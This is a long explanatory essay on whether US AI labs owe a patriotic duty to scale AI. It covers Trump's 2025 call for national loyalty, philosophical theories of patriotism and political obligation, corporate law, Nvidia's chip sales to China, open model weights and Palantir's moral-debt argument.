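# Whether AI labs should take a patriotic stance and treat AI growth as a national duty

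## How national duty became an argument about AI companies

Some American executives, investors and officials believe the country's AI companies have a duty to serve it, partly by building AI as fast as possible. Some critics think this misreads patriotism. Others think a race makes the country less safe, or worry that the policy leaves too much power with a few firms, or with a state that commands them. The dispute is older than ChatGPT, but it took much of its present form in July 2025, when President Donald Trump asked technology companies for national loyalty and told them what his government would do for them.

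### Frontier labs and what scaling costs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan a supply route, so the same product interests banks, hospitals and armies. Several companies prominent in this debate are not frontier labs. Nvidia and AMD design the chips that labs use, and Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and businesses.

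Scaling means making AI more capable by spending more on chips, data centres, electricity, data and research. To train a model, a lab runs vast amounts of text, code and images through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. More chips and more data have generally produced a more capable model. The lab also needs chips to run the finished model for customers, and all these chips need buildings, cooling and power.

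Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, based on plans announced by the end of the first-quarter earnings season (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The total is only a rough guide to the cost of scaling AI, because it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing and leaves out xAI and many other companies. Part of Amazon's and Microsoft's spending also goes toward computing power that they rent to labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

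Trump gave the US government's official reasons for caring about AI in an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. He called AI a foundational technology for economic growth, national security and global competitiveness. He said the United States should lead in developing frontier AI, and that other countries should adopt American technology, standards and rules. These aims are separate, because a country could build the best models and still see its allies buy someone else's. A country whose ministries and hospitals run on foreign models depends on whoever supplies them.

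A state's wish to lead in AI does not by itself give a lab a duty to help. People offer two further arguments for that duty. The moral-debt argument is that technology companies owe their country service because it made their success possible. The race argument is that labs should scale fast because a rival state, nearly always China in these discussions, would otherwise gain a dangerous lead. Either one can support a national-patriotic stance, meaning a company policy of giving its own country's interests special weight in what it builds, whom it serves and how fast it moves.

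### From Project Maven to the calls for a slower pace

The arguments reached their present form in a few steps.

- June 2018: Google told its staff that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees had signed a letter of protest.
- July 2024: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a *Washington Post* op-ed that a coalition of democracies under American leadership, and not authoritarian governments, should shape the future of AI.
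- July 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, and Trump told technology companies to put America first.
- April 2026: Palantir published a list of 22 points that included the moral-debt argument.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and Altman said that he agreed.

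In 2018, people argued about whether a technology company should work for the military at all. By 2025, the president was asking the whole industry for loyalty, and a year later the heads of two leading labs were asking for a slower pace. Altman took part in the debate in both years. His positions don't clearly conflict, because a person can want democracies to lead in AI and also want everyone to go more slowly. Whether a country can have both at once is one of the harder questions in the dispute.

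### The AI Action Plan

The White House released the plan, *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025 under a January executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists its main measures as deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export control. The plan is a programme for federal agencies and does not itself oblige labs to do anything.

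Trump signed three executive orders the same day to start carrying it out. Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025) reported that one would speed up permits for data centres and another would finance exports of American technology. The third aimed to stop AI models in government use from promoting diversity, equity and inclusion measures. It matters for what came later because it used the government's position as a customer to influence how companies build their models.

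### What Trump asked for and what he offered

Trump presented the plan at a summit in Washington. According to Nextgov's *Trump signs 3 executive orders to advance AI* (2025), the hosts were the *All-In* podcast and the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology investors and politicians together. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast, was also the White House's AI adviser, so Trump was speaking to a sympathetic audience.

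In the speech transcribed in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), Trump argued that the United States is in a fast competition over AI whether it likes it or not, and that the technology will determine much about the future of civilisation. If a foreign adversary wins, he said, American children will live under algorithms that serve contrary values. He concluded that American policy is therefore to do whatever it takes to lead. He conceded that AI brings peril as well as progress, but treated the peril as another reason for America to get there first. He also said that the United States was already far ahead of China and getting along with it very well, which makes his urgency somewhat harder to explain.

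He said that winning would demand "a new spirit of patriotism and national loyalty in Silicon Valley" and beyond. He accused much of the industry of "radical globalism", saying that large technology companies had enjoyed American freedom while building factories in China, hiring workers in India, keeping profits in Ireland and censoring their fellow citizens at home. He asked them to put America first and be "all in for America".

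The passage took a little over a minute in a speech of some 54 minutes, though Trump introduced it as perhaps the most important condition of winning. It was also vague. He did not ask any company to take military contracts, refuse Chinese customers, share its research with the government or train larger models by a given date. The complaints about factories and censorship fit device makers and social network owners better than a company like Anthropic, which has no factories. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025), the official record of the event, lists the people he mentioned. They include industry figures such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, but no head of a frontier lab.

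The offers were much more specific, and they took up far more of the speech:

- On copyright, he said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every book and article from which a model learns, although they may not copy or plagiarise one. China does not pay, he argued, so American firms need the same rules.
- On regulation, he wanted a single federal standard to override the laws of the states, because a company that operates in all fifty must otherwise obey the strictest.
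- On tax, he pointed to a law he had signed earlier that month, under which, as he described it, companies can write off the whole cost of equipment and buildings at once instead of over decades.
- On energy, he promised every company the right to build its own power plant and sell the surplus to the grid.
- On construction and trade, he promised very fast permits and help with exports of chips, software and data storage, and he recalled that he had repealed the Biden administration's limits on AI exports.

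Only some of these were within the president's power. A president can tell agencies to speed up a permit, but courts and Congress decide what copyright law allows, so on copyright he was stating a position. He signed another order on state laws in December 2025, documented in the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state's statute.

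Trump's list of offers included little money. He mocked the Biden administration's subsidies for chip factories, saying the recipients had plenty of cash and needed permits instead. He said the private sector could and should make virtually all of the investment, and that companies wanted to make it and only needed permission. If labs and their suppliers already want to build as fast as they can because they expect to profit, patriotism adds nothing to the result. It makes a difference only when duty and profit conflict, such as when a lab could earn more by selling to a rival state or when the country would be better off if the lab waited. Trump described no such case in the speech, and he did not make the offers depend on any proof of loyalty.

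He did tell one story about the limits of private power. He said that before he knew much about Nvidia, he had thought of breaking it up because someone had told him it held the entire market. He dropped the idea when he heard that a rival would need at least ten years to catch up, and he then asked Huang to stand for applause. He told the story as a joke, but it comes close to describing a national champion, a dominant private firm that a state favours because it expects the firm to serve national goals.

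### How companies and critics responded

Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described the day as a victory lap for "accelerationists", people who want to develop and deploy AI as quickly as possible. They expect speed to bring growth and scientific discoveries. Their version of the race argument is that if someone is bound to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, the United States had better do it before China. Goldman, who reported from the summit, thought that accelerationists had almost entirely displaced experts on fairness and accountability and researchers who warn of existential risk from Washington. She guessed that these groups would regain influence only if something went wrong and the public pushed back. Fourteen months later, the heads of labs were making the most prominent calls for a slower pace, a possibility she had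 not raised.

Other critics asked who would pay. In the Dayton Daily News report *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025), J.B. Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen called the plan a "sellout" and predicted that households would face higher electricity bills to subsidise cheap power for data centres. Trump's promise that companies could build their own power plants partly addresses this concern, since a data centre with its own supply draws less from the public grid. But companies would not have to build plants, and any that find the grid cheaper can keep using it.

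The heads of the labs replied publicly six weeks after the speech, at a White House dinner on 4 September 2025. In the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025), Altman thanks Trump for being pro-business and making "our companies and our entire country so successful". Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, calls AI a global race and thanks the administration for supporting companies instead of fighting them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reports plans to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. The president hosted the dinner and the White House chose the quotations, so they show what the executives were willing to say publicly but are poor evidence of what anyone privately believed. Most of what the executives said was thanks, and their firmest commitments were investments that also served their companies' own plans.

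### Three questions

Trump's speech ran together three questions that have separate answers.

Trump assumed that companies that had benefited from American freedom owed their country something in return. A person can agree and still deny that building AI faster is the right way to meet that obligation.

Whether fast scaling serves the country is largely a question of fact. It depends on whether a lead in AI makes a nation stronger, whether more spending keeps rivals behind or merely gives them more to copy, and whether rushing causes accidents. It also depends on what counts as serving the country. The national interest is what is good for a country's people and institutions over time, which may differ from what its current government wants.

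In July 2025, Trump left AI companies wide freedom and asked them to use it loyally. If AI becomes as powerful as he predicted, somebody will have to decide which uses to allow. The candidates include the executives whose companies build it, the president and the military who want to use it, and the legislators and judges who are supposed to restrain them all.

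## What patriotism could mean for a company

Trump asked technology companies for loyalty without describing how a loyal company behaves. People in this debate use "patriotism" for at least five kinds of conduct, and an argument for one of them may do little for the others:

- Patriotic language: praising the country in public and presenting the company's success as the nation's. This costs almost nothing.
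- Favouring one's own country in sales and access: serving American customers first, or turning away customers in a rival state. This can cost a lot of revenue.
- Working for the country's armed forces: selling to the military or to intelligence agencies, on whatever terms the two sides agree.
- Deferring to the government: doing what the administration wants when no law requires it. Obeying the law doesn't count, because foreign companies doing business in the country must obey it too.
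- Scaling fast as a duty: building as quickly as possible because the country needs it, even if a slower pace would pay better or seem safer.

Companies already support their country in some ways and decline to in others. When Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, it said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Anthropic has sold its models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and in September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Yet in 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand that it allow any lawful use of its models, and its chief executive wants the industry to slow down. These positions are consistent. Someone who thinks American soldiers should have the best tools has a reason to sell them today's models, but needs a further argument to show that the next model should come sooner.

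### A people, a constitution and a government

Philosophers have mostly asked what patriotism means for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009, revised 2025) starts from the philosopher Stephen Nathanson's definition of patriotism as special affection for one's country, identification with it, special concern for its well-being and willingness to make sacrifices for it.

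A patriotic company could be loyal to the people who live in its country, the constitution they live under or the government in office. These loyalties usually favour the same actions, but they can conflict, for example when a president asks a lab for a surveillance tool that the courts may find unconstitutional. Loyalty to the government favours building it, while loyalty to the constitution favours asking for legal authority first. Loyalty to the people favours building it if the tool would protect them, but not if it would be used against them.

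In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, MacIntyre (1984) set out the case for a demanding version of patriotism, aiming to clarify it rather than give a verdict. The case rests on three claims: people learn moral rules from a particular community, the goods that justify those rules exist in that community's life, and people need the community's support to keep behaving well. If all three are true, loyalty to the community is a condition of being moral at all. Nathanson objected that the community need not be a nation, since a person might learn morality from a family, a town or a religion. An engineer might also learn it from a profession.

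MacIntyre's patriot is loyal to "the nation conceived as a project", which links a shared past to a future that its members are responsible for bringing about. This patriot is loyal to a government or leader only if they serve that project, so a lab could oppose a president and still be patriotic in MacIntyre's sense. It would have less freedom to dissent when the nation's survival or other large interests were at stake. MacIntyre accepted that patriotism may then require supporting an enterprise that is bad for humanity as a whole, and he conceded that this makes it a permanent source of moral danger. A lab that held this view and believed a lead in AI was vital to the country might have to keep scaling even if it thought the world would be better off waiting.

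He also argued that a country's soldiers cannot make their service depend on their own judgment of each cause. A lab that supplies an army, by contrast, is a seller negotiating a contract, and armies have long bought equipment from firms that set conditions, so a state would need a different argument to demand the lab's obedience.

MacIntyre did not count it as patriotism to support a country only because it champions some ideal. Such a person cares about the ideal first, and people of every nationality have the same reason to help. Altman's 2024 argument that a coalition of democracies should shape AI rests largely on such an ideal. It may be a good reason to help America, but it is also a reason to help other democracies. A Japanese or French engineer can accept it as easily as an American, and it would no longer be a reason to help the United States if the country stopped being democratic.

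Nathanson's view, moderate patriotism, allows special concern for one's country within limits that apply to everyone. Marcia Baron similarly thought it good, on certain matters and within limits, for Americans to put American interests first, and equally good for Cubans to put Cuban interests first. A moderately patriotic lab could give American hospitals early access to a model or help defend American networks. It could not support an unjust war, and it would have to consider the harm to foreigners if rushing caused an accident. Its support would also depend on the country's conduct. Moderate patriotism more clearly permits a lab to favor its country than obliges it to. The philosopher Igor Primoratz argued that Baron and Nathanson may have shown only that their kind of patriotism is morally acceptable.

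Primoratz proposed what he called ethical patriotism, in which a citizen's special concern is that the country act justly, because citizens who benefit from its wrongs share some responsibility for them. A lab that adopted this view would consider it patriotic to refuse to take part in an injustice, and would give no particular weight to national power or wealth.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted citizens to be loyal to the laws and institutions of a free, democratic state rather than to a shared ancestry or culture. He called this constitutional patriotism, a term the political theorist Dolf Sternberger coined in 1979. A lab that followed Habermas would respect elections, legislation and court rulings, including those that went against it. It could challenge an order in court but would not help an official evade the courts. Constitutional patriotism would not require the lab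 to train larger models unless democratic institutions decided that it should.

Some critics doubt that principles alone can hold a country together. Galston (2018), in *In defense of a reasonable patriotism*, thought purely civic principles were too simple an answer to resurgent nationalism, though a tempting one. The problem may be smaller for a company, because it can adopt such principles as a rule without feeling moved by them. But they give little help with choices that the constitution leaves open, such as which lawful customers to serve or how quickly to build.

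### Whether a company can owe loyalty

All of this assumes that a company can have duties. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that it can. A corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of lines of authority and rules its members use to recognise a decision as the company's own. When a board approves a sale under those rules, the company has acted for reasons that may differ from any particular director's.

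Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the idea in *Group Agency* (2011), partly through a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors agree that their lab should accept a foreign customer only if the sale is both safe for the country and profitable.

| | Safe for the country? | Profitable? | Accept the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
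| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, yet a majority thinks the sale is safe, a majority thinks it is profitable, and a majority votes against it. To hold a consistent position, the company must overrule one of these majorities. List and Pettit concluded that a group's judgments are not just a sum of its members' judgments. They considered a group responsible when it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A lab deciding whom to serve seems to meet those conditions.

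A company can therefore answer for a decision, but it is harder to see how it could love a country. It can show special concern and accept a loss, which covers half of Nathanson's definition. The other half, affection and identification, has to come from people. A national-patriotic stance is only a policy, so a company can still adopt one, but it is then unclear whose feelings the policy expresses and who pays for it. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives who spend a company's money on social goals are in effect taxing its owners. The same complaint applies to an executive who gives up sales out of love of country.

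The staff may not share the feeling either. Shortly after saying "we are Americans first" in his July 2025 speech, Trump noticed three people in the audience who were not Americans, wished them luck and asked the others to treat them nicely, according to Roll Call's transcript. Frontier labs employ many people who are not Americans. On MacIntyre's account, only nationals can be patriotic about a nation, so a lab cannot reasonably ask an Indian or British researcher for American patriotism. It can ask them to follow a lawful company policy, and it can appeal to ideals they share. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so it would first have to settle which nation a national stance meant.

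Foreign customers have a weaker claim on a company's loyalty, but the company still has contractual obligations to them. A German hospital that builds its records system on an American model needs to know whether the supplier would cut it off in a dispute between the two governments. A lab that promises to put America first may lose business abroad, and the promise would work against the Trump administration's aim of getting other countries to adopt American AI.

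### What directors may do

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe to shareholders. That law leaves directors plenty of room to act patriotically. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally don't second-guess directors who inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest and honestly believe they are serving the company. The state's corporation statute also expressly allows a company to do any lawful business that its board considers an aid to government authority, and to donate to the public welfare, a war effort or the response to another national emergency.

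A board can usually defend turning down a Chinese customer as good for the company, because the sale might damage the company's reputation or lose it government contracts. The board would have a weaker defense if it openly said it was sacrificing shareholders' interests for the nation. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court rejected a measure that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had used to try to protect its community-service culture. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot pursue a policy that openly gives up on increasing its value for shareholders. Directors also may not knowingly break export law, however profitable that would be.

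A public benefit corporation has more freedom. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's for-profit arm took it in October 2025. But both companies describe their purpose as benefiting humanity, so a board that wanted to favour the United States would need to argue that doing so is a good way of helping everyone. Some philosophers defend ordinary patriotism similarly, as a division of labour in which people do the most good by looking after those nearest to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that patriots tend to find this defence alien, because it gives their compatriots priority only as a practical way of helping people in general.

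Only shareholders with a large enough stake, normally 2%, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. So directors of either kind of company may consider the nation's interest, but the nation as such cannot sue them for failing to.

### Nvidia's chip sales to China

The debate over Nvidia's sales to China shows that opposing sides can both claim to serve America's interests. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, spent years arguing for looser rules. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country".

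In *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025), Huang warned that policies that hurt China can hurt America too, sometimes more. He said about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and according to Fortune (2025) he thought it a mistake not to have them build on American technology. This is reasonable, because Nvidia's chips come with its own programming tools, and developers who have written software with those tools have a reason to keep buying the chips. If Chinese developers cannot buy them, they will turn to a domestic supplier and help it improve. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* (Fox Business), Huang describes Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, as "flourishing in our absence".

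Supporters of export controls argue that a chip sold to a Chinese company may strengthen a state that America might one day have to fight, because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI and AI has military uses. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang should put the nation first* calls China America's preeminent adversary and accuses it of trying to push the United States out of the Western Pacific. On this view, a large share of the Chinese market is not a national achievement if customers use the chips to catch up with the United States.

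Another argument concerns scarcity. The Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign-policy advocacy group, backed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to block exports of advanced chips to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, while American buyers were still waiting for theirs. Huang lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The dispute resembles MacIntyre's first example of a clash between patriotism and impartial morality, in which two communities need the same scarce resource. American buyers would have gained from the proposal, so Nvidia was not the only party whose view of the national interest suited its business.

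Huang said on a podcast that "China hawk" was a "badge of shame" and that such people were not patriotic, and his critics questioned his loyalty in return. These accusations don't help settle the dispute, because Huang could be right even though Nvidia profits from his argument, and the hawks could be right even if their motive were simple hostility to China. The two sides disagree mostly about whether sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips or help them build stronger AI sooner. They also disagree about how a near-term military risk compares with a longer-term commercial one. Neither side pays much attention to the Chinese hospitals and universities that would also use the chips, though a moderate patriot would have to give some weight to their interests.

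The government did not hold a steady position either. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the rule that followed in January. It replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such exports with case-by-case review, on several conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
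- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, an argument close to Huang's. The conditions on supply partly addressed the concern about scarcity. Washington kept its ban on exporting Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. On 16 November 2026, it issued a further rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

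Under constitutional patriotism, a company may argue for a different rule but must obey the one in force. This makes better sense of Nvidia's chip sales to China than equating patriotism with deference to the government. If patriotism meant deference, selling an H200 to an approved Chinese customer would have been disloyal in November 2025 and loyal in February 2026, which few people on either side would accept. The American Mind's *We Need Innovators Not Influencers* complains that Nvidia had gone further and was trying to make national policy. But lobbying is lawful and common, so the complaint needs evidence that officials yielded to Nvidia's influence rather than its arguments.

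On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. The chips had brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At the same time, Nvidia formed a board committee on national security and export controls. Giving up sales that the US government still allowed looks like the sort of sacrifice Nathanson had in mind, but Nvidia gave no reason. Its chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security changing the company's market, in The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and a company might say that out of loyalty or ordinary caution. The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it looks, because Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors, and some 600,000 H200s were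 waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Once a lab publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. The lab cannot choose who downloads the weights, so it can no longer favour its own country in access to that model.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, even though Meta's terms prohibited military use. Within days Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors, but the Chinese army could still use the models without permission.

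Mark Zuckerberg had answered the objection a few months earlier, arguing that rival states are good at espionage and could probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly deprive smaller companies, universities and allies. Another argument is that if American labs publish nothing good, foreign developers will build on Chinese open models, which are among the best available. The AI Action Plan encouraged American open models for a similar reason, that they could become global standards. A lab that publishes its models can therefore claim to be serving American influence, and even to be doing what the administration wants.

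Critics reply that theft takes effort and may fail, while publishing a model gives every rival a working copy for free. A licence is unlikely to stop a foreign army from using the model. Publishing may also bring less influence than it seems to, because a developer who has downloaded a model can keep using it without dealing with its maker again.

The strength of each argument depends on the model. If rivals already have something as good, publishing it gives them little and may win over users elsewhere. If the model is well ahead of theirs, or could help someone mount a serious cyberattack, the lab gives away much more. The lab could keep its best model private and publish an older one, which preserves some of the influence at a lower risk. The timing matters because a lab cannot recall weights that a foreign army has already copied, whereas Nvidia could stop shipping chips when its judgment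 or circumstances changed.

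## Whether AI companies owe a debt to their country

Moderate patriotism permits a lab to favour its country. People who make the moral-debt argument say a technology company must favour its country because it owes the country its success.

The best-known version of this argument comes from *The Technological Republic* (2025), in which Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, argue that the technology sector has an "affirmative obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary on X, titled *The Technological Republic, in brief*. Its first point is that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt" and that its engineers must take part in the nation's defence.

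### The argument in three premises

Karp and Zamiska tell a history more than they set out a proof, but their conclusion needs three premises:

1. The country supplied what the companies needed to succeed: research money, law, talent and security.
2. Anyone who gains that much from a country acquires an obligation to it.
3. Technology companies and their engineers should meet the obligation by helping to defend the nation.

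They support the first premise with examples from the Cold War. Fairchild, an early maker of semiconductors, built equipment for the CIA's spy satellites, and for a time factories in Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. The Pentagon research agency now called DARPA developed the forerunner of the internet. They also argue that Silicon Valley could not have risen without the West's protection of individual rights against the state.

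Karp and Zamiska mostly imply the second premise. In an excerpt adapted for The Free Press, they accuse people in Silicon Valley who oppose military work of free riding on a peace that only the military's threat of force makes possible. One of their examples is OpenAI, which prohibited military use of its technology when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 but was willing to sell to makers of consumer goods. OpenAI changed its policy on military use in early 2024.

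For the third premise, they argue that America's adversaries will build AI weapons whatever American engineers decide, and that if a Marine asks for a better rifle or better software, the country should build it.

The post drew 32 million views within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). The point about cultures attracted the most scrutiny. DW's *Palantir* (2026) quotes Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, who called the post "Technofascism pure!" and urged Europe to divest from the company. Much of this criticism was about Palantir and its worldview, and fewer people asked whether the debt exists.

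Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and now invests in defence companies, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning a debt. He argued in *Our Duties as Defense Technologists*, written during the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, that technological superiority is essential to the country's defence and that this "obligates technologists to participate". This duty comes from what the nation needs and what engineers can do, so it would apply even to a founder who had never received public money. It also depends on the need being real. Lonsdale reported that investors and young engineers were rushing into defence, and as more of them join, the country loses less when one lab stays out.

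### What the country supplied

Public money paid for some of the research that led directly to modern AI. The US Navy paid for the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. The National Science Foundation supported the Stanford research that became Google. In the early 2000s DARPA helped pay for Brook, a Stanford project that let programmers use graphics chips for general computing. Nvidia hired Ian Buck, who had led the project, and he created CUDA, the programming tools that tie many AI developers to Nvidia's chips.

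The balance between public and private research funding has changed since then. Gordon LaForge writes in his review *Where Are the Moonshots?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) that annual federal spending on research and development rose from $5 billion in 1956 to nearly $15 billion in 1967. Industry overtook the government as the largest funder in 1981. As a share of the economy, the government now spends about a third of what it did in the 1960s, and LaForge notes that the commercial sector is developing AI almost entirely by itself. Any debt a frontier lab owes for research money is therefore mostly for foundational work that others did decades ago.

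Scientists published most of the early research behind AI, so anyone can use it, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek has drawn on it as freely as OpenAI has. If using American research were enough to create a debt to the United States, DeepSeek would owe one too, but nobody suggests that DeepSeek should help defend the country.

Much of what American AI labs rely on came from abroad. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto set off the present AI boom with a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. They trained it on two graphics cards from the American company Nvidia, using labelled images that an American university team had assembled. But Canadian public funds had helped to keep this line of research going when few others wanted it. One of the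 three, Geoffrey Hinton, had moved to Canada in 1987 partly because he did not want to depend on the Pentagon, which funded much of American AI research at the time. Another, his student Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Today the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that labs use, with machines from the Dutch company ASML.

The same is true of talent. Many engineers at American labs went to school and university in India, China or Europe, where other taxpayers paid for their education. The United States attracted them with good graduate schools, high wages and the chance to start a company, which gives it some claim too. But a company can owe several countries, and the first premise gives no reason to honor only one of those debts.

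Some critics agree that AI companies owe a debt, but think they owe it to someone other than their country. Webb, in *Palantir*, argues that Silicon Valley was built on land taken by force and on forced labour, and that an honest account of the debt would start with the people who lost their land or were forced to work. Pedersen, in *A Republic, If You Can Build It*, thinks the companies owe the whole world.

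Law and security are the stronger part of Karp and Zamiska's case, because a lab gets them from the country where it operates. A lab in San Francisco relies on American courts to enforce its contracts and on American forces to deter attacks, but so does every other business there. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) points out that the argument applies equally to Wall Street firms and older manufacturers, and Backer (2026), responding to the first of the 22 points, wrote that everyone owes a moral debt to the Republic. Karp and Zamiska could reply that few people can write the software an army needs. That is true, but it singles out engineers for their ability, which is Lonsdale's argument.

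### Whether benefits create an obligation

Philosophers have long argued about whether people owe their country a debt, usually to explain why people should obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* finds the main theories in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates refuses to escape from prison before his execution. He acknowledges that he owes the laws of Athens his birth, nurture and education, which hints at a duty of gratitude. He also suggests that disobeying them would be unfair, which points towards what philosophers now call fair play.

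Gratitude is the closer match for the phrase "moral debt". In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher John Simmons argued that we owe gratitude only if the benefactor made a special effort or sacrifice, and gave the benefit intentionally, voluntarily and for the right sort of reason. The recipient must also have wanted the benefit, and it must not have been forced on them.

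Cold War research money meets some of these conditions better than others. Taxpayers did make a sacrifice, though a compulsory one. The Pentagon funded computing research to get better weapons and communications, and it got them, so it looks more like the researchers' customer than their benefactor. Karp and Zamiska partly answer this objection by citing a November 1944 letter in which President Franklin Roosevelt asked how wartime research methods could serve the country in peace, including its health and welfare. Some public support was generous in that sense, though much of it was not.

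Gratitude also does not settle what to do. If a neighbour drives someone to hospital, that person should be grateful and perhaps help in return one day, but the neighbour can't demand that they repaint his house. *Fixed Content of Political Obligations* (1998), a political theory paper, treats this vagueness as a difficulty for gratitude theories and argues that fair play overcomes it.

H.L.A. Hart stated the principle of fair play in 1955. When people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from others who have benefited. For example, someone who enjoys clean air because the neighbours have given up burning coal should not light a coal fire. John Rawls added in 1964 that this duty applies only if the enterprise is just and the person has accepted its benefits.

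Robert Nozick attacked the principle in 1974 with an example. Suppose the people in a neighbourhood set up a public-address system, and each of 365 adults takes a day to run it by doing things like playing records and telling stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, even if you had benefited, because you never agreed to the arrangement and might prefer to spend the day on something else. He argued that people cannot create a debt just by giving you something and then asking for payment.

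Defenders of fair play can answer that Nozick's listener received a benefit without accepting it, a distinction Simmons developed. He argued that to accept a benefit, a person must have either tried to get it or taken it willingly and knowingly. Someone who merely hears music through a window has done neither. Most citizens likewise receive national defence whether they want it or not, so Simmons concluded that fair play binds few of them.

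A company is in a different position from most citizens because its founders choose where to set it up. Many founders moved from overseas to California because they wanted American investors, courts and universities. A team that applies for a federal grant has also sought out a public benefit. By 1971, Rawls thought that fair play did not bind citizens in general but did bind people who had used the system to advance their own interests, and that the better-off were more likely to have done so. This view also supports Karp and Zamiska, since the founders of a successful technology company are about as clear an example of such people as any.

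The philosopher George Klosko offered another reply to Nozick. He argued that some goods, such as physical security, are so important that we can presume everybody wants them, and that simply receiving them creates a duty of fair play. The public-address system in Nozick's example is not one of these goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* reports the main objection, that the duty now seems to come from the importance of the good rather than from receiving it. If so, people have a natural duty to help supply essential goods to their compatriots, whatever they have received themselves. This again leads towards Lonsdale's argument from need.

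So the second premise is plausible for a company, probably more so than for an ordinary citizen.

### Whether taxes and obedience are enough

However, the theories support less than Karp and Zamiska want. *Political Obligations of Obedience and of Participation* begins from a standard definition of political obligation as a moral duty to obey the laws of one's country. A lab that obeys the law and pays its taxes has already met the obligation that most theorists were trying to justify.

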